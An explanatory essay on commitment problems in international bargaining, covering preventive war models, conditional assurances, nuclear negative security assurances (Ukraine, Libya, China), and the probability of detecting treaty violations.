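Suppose A and B divide one unit of something valuable in every period, such as the income from a disputed oilfield. Both value a unit in the next period at 0.9 of a unit now, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. One unit in every period from now on is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, of which the first period contributes 1 and all later periods contribute 9.

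Either state can go to war. The winner gets the whole unit in every period from then on, but war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period. B is growing stronger, so its chance of winning a war will rise from 0.4 now to 0.7 in the next period and stay there.

If A fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning, so it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period, or 5 in total. B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a period, or 3 in total. War wastes 2 of the 10 units. Both would do better if they agreed to give A 0.6 and B 0.4 in every period, for totals of 6 and 4.

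B cannot be trusted to keep that agreement, however honest it is today. From the second period, A could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a period from fighting, so B can demand 0.8 and A will accept. The most B can offer A now is the entire first unit. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 to A, which is less than the 5 it expects from war.

| A's prospects | First period | Each later period | Total value |
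|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B promises A 0.6 for ever and keeps its word | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| A goes to war now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B gives A everything now, then uses its new strength | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

In Fearon's general formula, the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c is the total cost of war to the declining state. Here c is 1, because 0.1 in every period is worth 1 altogether. The left side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23 and the right side is 0.01, so A attacks. Peace becomes possible only if B's later chance of winning stays below about 0.456.

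The example lets B dictate the later terms. Powell's approach instead considers the most that B could credibly promise. B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a period from a later war, so it would never settle for less, but it might leave A the other 0.4. Peace would then be worth 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 to A. That is well above 2.8 but still below 5, so A would fight even if B offered the most generous terms it could be relied on to keep. Under this assumption, peace becomes possible if B's later chance of winning stays below about 0.656.

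Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the amount that peace would save. What B can secure by fighting rises from 3 now to 6 in the next period. The later figure is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 today, so the shift is 5.4 − 3 = 2.4. Avoiding war would save only 2, so bargaining fails.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If B's chance rose from 0.4 to 0.7 in six steps of 0.05, A would never have reason to fight in this example, even if B set the terms. In the first period, war would be worth 5 to A, while accepting the whole unit and facing a slightly stronger B in the next period would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. A would still end up with only 0.2 a period, but no single step would weaken it enough to justify a war.

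B therefore has good reason to limit its own growth. If it could hold its later chance of winning to 0.456, it would get a peace worth about 5 to it instead of a war worth 3. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength for this reason. He sees the same logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Such a limit can prevent the war when B's promise could not, because it reduces what B will be able to demand later.

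Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily an attack. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its position but cannot, because both sides know the guarantee would be worthless once it dominated.

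German leaders had such fears about Russia in 1914. They expected its army to grow and thought Russia would then press harder in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary, their main ally. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks the fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

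The problem can also arise when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he apparently considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they could not trust him not to use the islands to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. According to Powell, the weaker state may go on conceding without a fight if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes the other side much stronger.

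Unlike war in the model, real wars rarely settle anything for good. France helped defeat Germany in 1918 and fell to it in 1940. If a defeated rival may recover, fighting now is less attractive. The cost of war can also rule it out. In the example, if war cost each side 0.5 or more in every period, A would do no better by fighting even if peace left it with nothing after the first period. The high cost of nuclear war may help explain why nuclear-armed states have gone through large shifts in power without fighting a major war against each other.

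### Why assurances are conditional

The American strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat needs to come with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" must also persuade his target that he will not shoot if the target stops. If he is going to shoot anyway, the target has no reason to obey. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, trace the idea to Schelling's 1966 work and argue that scholars then spent decades studying what makes threats credible but neglected assurances.

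An assurance of this kind is conditional by design. It applies if the other side complies, and the threat applies if it does not. Suppose B instead promised never to use force against A, whatever A did. If A believed the promise, it could seize B's territory without fear. But A probably would not believe it, because B would have strong reason to fight back. By asking for an unconditional promise, A is asking B to give up a means of protecting itself.

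Schelling also saw that some assurances are easier to believe than others. A state that wants to deter an attack is already holding back and promises only to continue, but a state that demands a concession has to show that it won't come back for another. That is hard to show in advance without a long record of keeping its word.

Power makes a state's assurances harder to believe, because a state that can easily carry out its threats can also easily punish a target that has complied. Cebul and colleagues tested this in a nationally representative survey experiment in which Americans read about an imaginary dispute with China. The researchers varied China's power and whether it had shown restraint after earlier disputes. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a reputation for restraint made its assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing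 to accept China's demands when they believed both its threats and its assurances. Citizens responding to an imaginary crisis may behave differently from leaders in a real one, but the results fit several historical cases.

In 1950 the United States tried to keep China out of the Korean War, but American troops had crossed into North Korea, and Mao Zedong concluded that war was coming whatever Washington promised. Iraqi officials reached a similar view of the United States in the 1990s. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam Hussein's closest colleagues, complained that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack "either if we implement or not implement" the inspectors' demands. Cebul and colleagues cite both cases. They also describe Libya as a success, at least initially, because Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that Washington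 would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him. The cases suggest that a credible assurance can produce an agreement but may not last long afterwards.

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the underlying difficulty the assurance dilemma and illustrates it with bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his 2025 book on coercion, explains that the steps governments take to make their threats more severe and believable also weaken their assurances. For example, moving bombers closer to a country makes an attack easier whether or not that country complies.

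According to *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a game-theoretic study, states can often use threats to get better terms within a range that both sides prefer to war, whereas assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A state that expects an attack whether or not it concedes is in the second situation. It needs evidence that its compliance will change what the other side does, and an unconditional promise cannot provide that evidence.

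### Absolute security

Henry Kissinger made a different argument against demands for complete safety in *A World Restored* (1957), his study of European diplomacy after the Napoleonic Wars. In a passage that Killian reproduces, he argued that every state feels threatened at times, but nothing can reassure what he called a revolutionary power, a state that rejects the existing international order. Such a state considers itself safe only once it has neutralised its opponent, so its absolute security means "absolute insecurity for all the others". Kissinger added that it may be sincere, and its motives may even be defensive.

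His reasoning is strongest when the same weapons serve for defence and attack. If state A must be certain that state B could never hurt it, B must give up every weapon that could reach A, including those that deter A from attacking. B then depends on A's goodwill, which is the position A refused to accept for itself. The conflict is less severe when states can defend themselves without threatening others. Fortifications may make both sides safer, and so may nuclear forces that can survive a first strike but cannot disarm the enemy. Both states can then be fairly, though not absolutely, secure.

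Kissinger's argument applies when a government rejects every promise as insufficient and asks for the other side's means of defence instead. It does not apply directly to a demand for a promise, which disarms no one. At Ems, Gramont demanded only a promise, which would not have required Prussia to give up any soldiers.

### When one violation would be fatal

A state that could not survive a betrayal has a strong case for demanding certainty. It would have no chance to learn from its mistake or to punish the other side, and damage to the violator's reputation would come too late to help. A small country that its neighbour could overrun in days may reasonably refuse to give up its army in return for a promise, even one it thinks the neighbour will probably keep.

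Large advantages from striking first put both sides in this position. Suppose A has a 0.65 probability of winning if it attacks first but only 0.4 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1. A will refrain from attacking only if peace gives it at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. B has a 0.6 probability of winning if it strikes first, so it needs at least 0.5. Together they need 1.05, but there is only 1 to divide. Fearon shows that no division can keep both sides from attacking when the advantage from striking first, here 0.25, exceeds their combined costs of war, here 0.2.

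He doubts that the advantage has often been so large. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. Smaller advantages still make agreement harder because they leave fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If one country built it first and gained a decisive military lead, other states could no longer punish that country for breaking earlier agreements. They might therefore attack before it gained that lead, even if they would gladly accept a share of the technology's benefits. The post estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain such a lead, but this figure is the author's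 judgement and not the result of a model. The argument weakens if rivals would catch up quickly or could still retaliate.

The post suggests two ways to make such promises believable. Better lie detection might show that leaders mean to keep a treaty, and countries might build AI systems that refuse to help their own government overpower others. Lie detection would help with the fourth premise but not the third, since an honest leader can have a dishonest successor. An AI system that refused such orders would address both, but only if other states could verify its behaviour and no later government could retrain or replace it.

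Even a state facing destruction has to compare a doubtful promise with its alternatives. Suppose peace is worth 6 to state A if state B keeps its promise and nothing if B breaks it, while war now is worth 5. A should accept the promise only if it thinks B is more than 83 per cent likely to keep it. If war now were worth only 1, because both sides had nuclear weapons, 17 per cent would be enough. In either case, A could also be destroyed if it refused the promise and fought or raced to build more weapons. A therefore has better reason to insist that B stay too weak to destroy it with a single violation, or that A keep enough forces to survive one, than to refuse any promise that is less than certain.

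## Unconditional promises not to use nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s, states without nuclear weapons have asked the nuclear-armed states for negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against them. States without nuclear weapons cannot respond to a nuclear attack in kind, so a single broken promise could be fatal to them. China has given this assurance without conditions, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France have given it with exceptions.

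### From 1968 to 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. During the drafting, the Soviet Union proposed a clause banning nuclear attacks on members that had no nuclear weapons on their territory. The ban would not have protected West Germany, where the United States kept some of its weapons, and Washington refused.

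The other members got Security Council Resolution 255 instead. It recognised that the Council would have to act at once if anyone attacked a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons, and it welcomed the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to help the victim. A veto could block the promised help, and none of the three countries promised not to make such an attack itself. Ten Council members voted for the resolution, and five, including France and India, abstained.

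The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first gave negative assurances in 1978, at a UN General Assembly session on disarmament. The United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, unless such a state joined a nuclear-armed partner in attacking the United States or its allies. Britain made much the same promise. The Soviet promise covered states that renounced nuclear weapons and had none on their soil.

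In April 1995, a month before NPT members decided whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, all five nuclear states restated their assurances, and the Security Council took note of them in Resolution 984. Russia adopted the Western exception for attacks made alongside a nuclear power. The United States regarded its statement as only a political commitment. Some lawyers disagree, because in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself merely by announcing publicly that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests.

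The clearest legally binding assurances are in the protocols to treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region. All five nuclear states have ratified the protocol for Latin America. The United States has signed but not ratified those for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. For decades none of the five signed the protocol for Southeast Asia, partly because that zone includes large areas of sea. Several nuclear states attached reservations when they joined protocols, which restored the exceptions that the protocols leave out. A paper from the preparations for the 2026 review of the NPT, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), urged the nuclear states to ratify the remaining protocols and discuss how to remove their reservations.

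### The exceptions

| State | States covered by its assurance | Exceptions and reservations | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | All states without nuclear weapons, and all nuclear-weapon-free zones | None stated | Ruled out "at any time or under any circumstances" |
| United States (2022) | NPT members "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations" | Any state outside that group | Kept open |
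| Britain (2021) | NPT members not in "material breach" of those obligations | May review the promise if chemical, biological or comparable new threats require it | Kept open |
| France | NPT members that respect their non-proliferation commitments | Right of self-defence | Kept open |
| Russia (1995, 2024) | NPT members | Attacks made with a nuclear state's support; conventional aggression that poses a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territory | Kept open |

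The American, British and French promises depend on the other state's compliance, and each government can decide for itself whether that state has complied. Iran belongs to the NPT, but the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection duties in 2025, so Iran can hardly rely on the American assurance.

Defenders of the exceptions say that these deter attacks with other weapons, and they usually cite the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that the American people would demand the strongest possible response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had both but did not use them, and Tariq Aziz later said this was because Iraq feared nuclear retaliation. The threat may have deterred chemical attacks, but the same letter also warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oilfields, and Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells. Bush had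 also privately decided not to use nuclear weapons.

Non-nuclear states reply that they made their renunciation legally binding and let inspectors check it, but received a promise with exceptions in return. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) gives the Non-Aligned Movement's version of this argument, which is that its members gave up the bomb unconditionally. That slightly overstates their commitment, since the NPT has a withdrawal clause much like New START's. Still, a state that stays in the treaty has to obey it whether or not the nuclear powers feel secure.

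### The drafts of 2026

NPT members review the treaty about every five years, and they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to negotiate a final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a revised draft on 13 May. According to *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial online comparison of the texts, this draft recognised that non-nuclear members have a legitimate interest in receiving "effective, universal, unconditional, non-discriminatory and irrevocable legally binding security assurances" from all five nuclear states. The next draft, four days later, mentioned only "unequivocal and legally binding" assurances. An unequivocal promise can still have exceptions if it states them clearly. The later draft also dropped a plan for a dedicated body to work on these assurances at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva.

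The comparison has no official standing, but its quotations on other subjects match those in the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The United Nations' official account, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), confirms that by the fourth revision the stronger wording on legally binding assurances had disappeared or become weaker. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, reports that the Arab Group complained at the end of the conference that the final draft reflected none of its demands on assurances.

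Other commitments were also dropped or weakened. In the 13 May draft, states were asked to adopt no-first-use postures, but the United States and Russia opposed this, and the final draft omitted the idea. In a 21 May text, the nuclear states were asked only to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce risks (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*). The same text moved the declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" from the preamble to the first operative paragraph. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, found that the five nuclear states, despite their disputes, had worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts.

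Viet never put the final draft forward for adoption. The main obstacle was a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticising Iran by name and that Iran refused to accept this. Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that other disputes might have blocked the document even without this one, and that even this draft was much weaker than what members had agreed at earlier conferences.

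### Ukraine

Ukraine inherited strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and some forty heavy bombers. Moscow held the launch codes, but Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles, so Ukraine might in time have taken control of them. It could not make or maintain the warheads without a new industry that it could not afford, and keeping them would have set both Washington and Moscow against it.

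In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for the work. Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state on 5 December 1994, the day its president signed the Budapest Memorandum, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

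The memorandum has six short paragraphs. The United States, Russia and Britain committed themselves to:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
3. refrain from economic coercion;
4. seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
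5. not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state;
6. consult if questions arise about these commitments.

The American negotiators of the Budapest Memorandum avoided the word "guarantee" because they were unwilling to promise troops and because a military guarantee would have needed a treaty, which they doubted the Senate would approve. The only help the memorandum required the other signatories to seek for Ukraine was action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

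Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations provided for in paragraph 6, and the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, was also in Paris but did not join them. Putin had argued the day before that if Ukraine had gone through a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, which contradicts paragraphs 1 and 2.

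On 19 February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for consultations again and warned that if they failed, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the decisions of 1994. Russia invaded five days later. It has broken its promises about borders and force, but it has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The exception in paragraph 5 makes that restraint less secure than it sounds, because Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia with American, British and French missiles, and Russia's 2024 doctrine treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

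Many Ukrainians now think giving up the weapons was a mistake. Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them because Russia would one day threaten it. He was right about the threat, but a Ukrainian deterrent would have taken years to build, and Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before it was ready.

### Libya

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American and British teams took away centrifuge parts, uranium and bomb designs within months. Sanctions ended, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi, and in March the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, and rebels killed him in October.

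North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless. But Libya's case differs from Ukraine's. Libya never had a nuclear weapon, was probably years from making one, and had broken its NPT commitment by trying. Its leaders received diplomatic assurances but no public document like the Budapest Memorandum. The attack followed an uprising that nobody had foreseen in 2003, and the Security Council had authorised it, unlike Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

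NATO did not break any negative security assurance either, because those promises cover only nuclear weapons. But a state that has given up the bomb has at least as much reason to fear conventional bombing. Libya's experience still supports North Korea's main point, because Gaddafi had disarmed partly in return for his own safety, and eight years later he had nothing left to deter the governments that had reassured him.

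### China's pledge

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and declared the same day that it would never be the first to use one. This no-first-use pledge covers nuclear-armed rivals too, so it is broader than a negative security assurance. China has repeated both the pledge and the assurance ever since, most recently at the 2026 conference. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign reporters that China would have to answer with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked its territory with conventional ones. The Chinese government called this his personal view.

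Other governments can at least judge whether China's weapons fit its promise. For most of the time since 1964, China's forces suited a policy of striking second. It had perhaps 200 to 300 warheads and is thought to have kept most of them in central storage, away from the missiles. Many of the missiles used liquid fuel and took hours to prepare. A country planning a surprise attack would want its warheads already mounted and its missiles ready to launch, because foreign satellites might see crews bringing out the warheads and mounting them.

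Those signs have weakened since about 2020. In 2021 American researchers found more than 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern and western deserts. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles into over 100 of them. It put the arsenal at slightly over 600 warheads in 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China might for the first time be keeping a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. China also sends submarines on patrol more often now, and these cannot store their warheads separately from their missiles. It is also building satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning, before incoming missiles land.

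None of this proves that China's policy has changed. American missile defences and precise conventional weapons might have destroyed most of the old force, so even a state that intends only to retaliate would have reason to expand it. Launching on warning is compatible with no first use as long as the warning is correct. Even 1,000 warheads would not let China disarm the United States, whose submarines could still fire back. But other countries must now take more on trust. The old force made a sudden nuclear strike difficult whatever Chinese leaders wanted. China now has loaded silos and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so it could use a few nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan if its leaders chose to.

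China has also tried to turn its pledge into a treaty. In 1994 it gave the other four nuclear states a draft in which all five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Russia agreed to a bilateral version that September, and the two countries repeated it in their 2001 friendship treaty. The United States, Britain and France declined. China raised the idea again at an NPT meeting in July 2024, and American officials asked how it fitted with the growth of China's arsenal. The Arms Control Association reports that China objected in May 2026 to a call for wider arms control talks, partly because Washington's plan for them left out the no-first-use proposal.

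The main American objection is that Japan, South Korea and NATO members rely partly on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional or biological attack on them. The Biden administration considered a no-first-use policy and concluded in 2022 that it would bring "an unacceptable level of risk". Russia openly threatens first use in its doctrine. China gives up less by ruling out first use because it has strong conventional forces and no allies under its nuclear protection. A treaty would make the pledge legally binding for all five states, but compliance would be no easier to verify.

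### What such promises are worth

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The assurances cannot fully explain this restraint, because it began before them and extended to states they did not cover. British warships sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982 with nuclear depth charges on board. Argentina had not joined the NPT and Britain's assurance did not cover it, but there is no sign that Britain seriously considered using the weapons against it.

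The promises probably help sustain the restraint, because they give other governments a standard to appeal to. In November 2022, after months of Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, Xi Jinping said publicly that the world should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later said he had reason to believe that China had also warned Moscow directly. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether this affected Putin's decisions, but China could take this position without contradicting its own policy, which would have been harder for the United States.

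A government that breaks an assurance also faces political consequences, though usually too late to help the victim. Russia has faced heavy sanctions since 2022 for the invasion as a whole, and probably would have faced them even without the Budapest Memorandum. Other countries are harmed too, because Ukraine's experience makes it harder to persuade the next state to disarm in return for a signed assurance. According to Chatham House, a persistent bloc of non-nuclear states pressing for better promises could make obstruction more politically damaging for the five recognised nuclear powers, but would not transform their behaviour on its own.

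A promise that cannot be checked is the least useful kind to military planners. In June 1982 the Soviet Union pledged at the United Nations never to use nuclear weapons first, but NATO did not change its plans. After Germany reunified, researchers found records in East German archives that described Warsaw Pact exercises with early nuclear strikes on the West. Historians disagree about how closely such exercises matched Soviet war plans. Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993, when its conventional army had grown weak and it had more reason to want the option of using nuclear weapons first.

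## When a checkable commitment is enough

NATO's planners disregarded the Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982 because they had no way to check it. A promise that outsiders can check is more useful, but being checkable does not by itself make it safe to rely on. In March 1936 anyone could see that Germany had broken its promise to keep troops out of the Rhineland, and France still lost its buffer.

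State A can rely on a commitment by state B, without trusting B, if four things are true:

1. Breaking the commitment leaves evidence.
2. Monitors are likely to find the evidence.
3. They find it in time for A to respond.
4. A's response takes away what B gained.

A commitment must pass every part of this test. If a government promises not to hand military decisions to a computer and then does so, it may leave no evidence that outsiders could ever see. Secret work on biological weapons leaves plenty of evidence, but the convention that bans it has no inspectors to look for it. If A discovers a hidden missile force on the eve of an attack, it has found the evidence too late. When Germany remilitarized the Rhineland, the commitment passed every part of the test except the response.

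A commitment can also do fairly well on every part and still be weak. Suppose a violation has a 90 per cent chance of leaving usable evidence, and monitors have an 80 per cent chance of finding that evidence and, if they find it, a 70 per cent chance of finding it early enough. The chance of timely detection is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent.

Better monitoring can raise that figure but never to 100 per cent. Albertson (2024) points out in *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment* that states make these agreements with adversaries, and that each accepts some discomfort because it prefers the agreement to the status quo. A needs to know how much uncertainty it can tolerate.

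### When cheating does not pay

Suppose B gains G if it cheats and A does not find out in time, and suffers a net loss of L if A does. If p is the chance of timely detection, B can expect to gain

(1 − p)G − pL

by cheating. Complying gives it 0, so cheating does not pay if

p > G/(G + L)

If G and L are both 10, p has to be above 0.5. If G is 90 and L is still 10, p has to be above 0.9. An 80 per cent chance of detection would be more than enough in the first case, but in the second it leaves B with an expected gain of 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = 10.

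A decisive prize, such as the ability to disarm A completely, raises the required p towards 1. With L at 10, p must exceed 0.99 if G is 990 and 0.999 if G is 9,990. No inspectorate could honestly promise such figures. A could threaten a harsher punishment to raise L, but B may not believe the threat if carrying it out would badly hurt A.

Reducing the gain from cheating is often easier. If A keeps submarines that would survive a surprise attack, a secret missile force is worth much less to B. If G falls from 90 to 10, the required p falls from 0.9 to 0.5 with no extra inspections.

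L is a net figure, so it depends on what A's response achieves. Suppose B gains 10 by cheating and then loses 4 to sanctions. If A also makes B give up the gain, L is 4 and p must exceed about 0.71. If B keeps the gain, it ends up 6 ahead even when A catches it, so certain detection would not deter it.

The formula assumes that a government knows the odds of detection and is indifferent to risk. Real governments have to guess those odds, so deterrence depends on the chance of detection that B expects. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that some uncertainty about a rival's monitoring helps to deter violations. But it also quotes Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator in the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), who suspected that Moscow underestimated American monitoring and would be more wary of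 cheating if it knew more. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary says that better detection is expected to deter more, but calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The condition is therefore better for comparing agreements than for calculating whether a particular government will cheat.

A state that expects a decisive advantage may also refuse to join an agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare and monitor their largest AI training runs. He argues that both might want it if neither expected a small lead to last. If a large enough lead brought a lasting advantage, the leader would have no reason to warn its rival.

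### Finding the evidence

Inspectors rarely check everything. Suppose B has declared 30,000 sealed containers and 1 per cent of them are missing. Each container that inspectors choose at random has a 99 per cent chance of being in place. If they check 300, the chance that all of them are there is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. The size of the stock makes little difference, because with the same share missing, 300 checks would work about as well on three million containers and slightly better on a thousand.

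The number of checks needed depends on the share that is missing. If it were 0.1 per cent, 300 checks would find a gap only about 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent. Governments therefore have to decide how large a violation worries them before they can set the number of checks.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives two settings for the agency's sampling plans, a "high" detection probability of 90 per cent and a "low" one of 20 per cent. If 1 per cent of the containers were missing, inspectors would need about 230 checks for the high setting and 23 for the low one. A 20 per cent chance of detection deters only a state that, if caught, would lose more than four times what it hoped to gain.

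Random checks of declared items cannot detect undeclared sites. B could keep all 30,000 containers in order and hide others in an unlisted warehouse. Baker found that the IAEA's older nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite them. The agency responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and access.

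Baker's review is more encouraging about the strongest systems. He found no known major failure in the IAEA's system under the stronger agreements, in the inspections of American and Russian missiles, or in the international sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. These systems detected every known serious violation, but there were at most a few, and any undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

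Monitors can find more violations by combining methods. If satellites, inspectors and informants each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation, and their chances are independent, all three miss it 12.5 per cent of the time, so at least one finds it 87.5 per cent of the time. If any trick that defeats one method also defeats the others, the second and third methods add nothing and the figure stays at 50 per cent.

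Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose that in a quarter of cases B has a spy in A's monitoring agency who helps it evade all three methods. Each method still finds half of all violations if it finds two-thirds of those the spy does not protect. The three methods together then have about a 72 per cent chance of detecting a violation. An agency that adds a new satellite should therefore ask whether B could evade it in the same way as the old ones.

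Large violations give monitors more chances to detect them. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter from 1985, concludes that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to keep secret. It examines an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking factory buildings and uses them in a surprise attack. Soviet leaders would have had to assemble missiles 25 to 30 metres long all over the country, supply them with warheads and crews, and keep everyone quiet for years. If such a plan had ten separate stages, each with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, it would have an 89 per cent chance of coming to light.

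The Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people in breach of the 1972 convention, is a serious exception to SIPRI's rule. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's real scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Much of the work took place in laboratories that also had civilian uses. The rule works best for large, distinctive objects such as missiles.

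### False alarms

Monitors also make the opposite mistake and suspect states that are complying. Suppose states cheat in 1 per cent of inspection periods, and the monitoring system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those periods and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 periods, states cheat in 100, which produce 90 alarms. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

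Because most alarms are false, A would usually punish an honest state if it cancelled the agreement or imposed sanctions after every alarm, but it would miss the real violations if it ignored alarms. A therefore needs a procedure for clarifying alarms, such as a request for an explanation followed by a visit. If A followed each alarm with a second, independent check that had the same error rates, the second check would confirm 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones. The probability that a state failing both checks was cheating would then be about 77 per cent.

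The IAEA handles the problem in a similar way. According to its 2001 glossary, the agency usually sets the probability of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, to limit the number of cases it has to investigate. Inspectors who find a mismatch in a plant's records first treat it as a discrepancy, which may have an innocent cause. If the mismatch involves enough material for a bomb, they classify it as a possible anomaly. A broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in can also count as an anomaly.

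A real breach can also be unintended. In 1975 it emerged that CIA researchers had kept samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed. SIPRI classes this as an unintended violation because subordinates had disobeyed an order meant to bring the United States into compliance. A foreign inspector who found the samples would have had good evidence of a breach, but might have wrongly concluded that keeping them was American policy.

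Clarification can fail if seeking it would reveal too much. In the early 1980s, American officials complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests. The unratified SALT II treaty forbade such encryption if it impeded verification. Soviet officials reportedly asked which data the United States needed and could not get. The Americans were reluctant to answer because a reply would have revealed how well they could intercept Soviet signals.

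How far A should trust an alarm also depends on how likely it thought B was to cheat beforehand. With the same error rates, a government that put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent should consider an alarm 95 per cent likely to be right, compared with 15 per cent for a government that put it at 1 per cent. Two reasonable governments could therefore look at the same satellite picture and disagree about whether to act on it.

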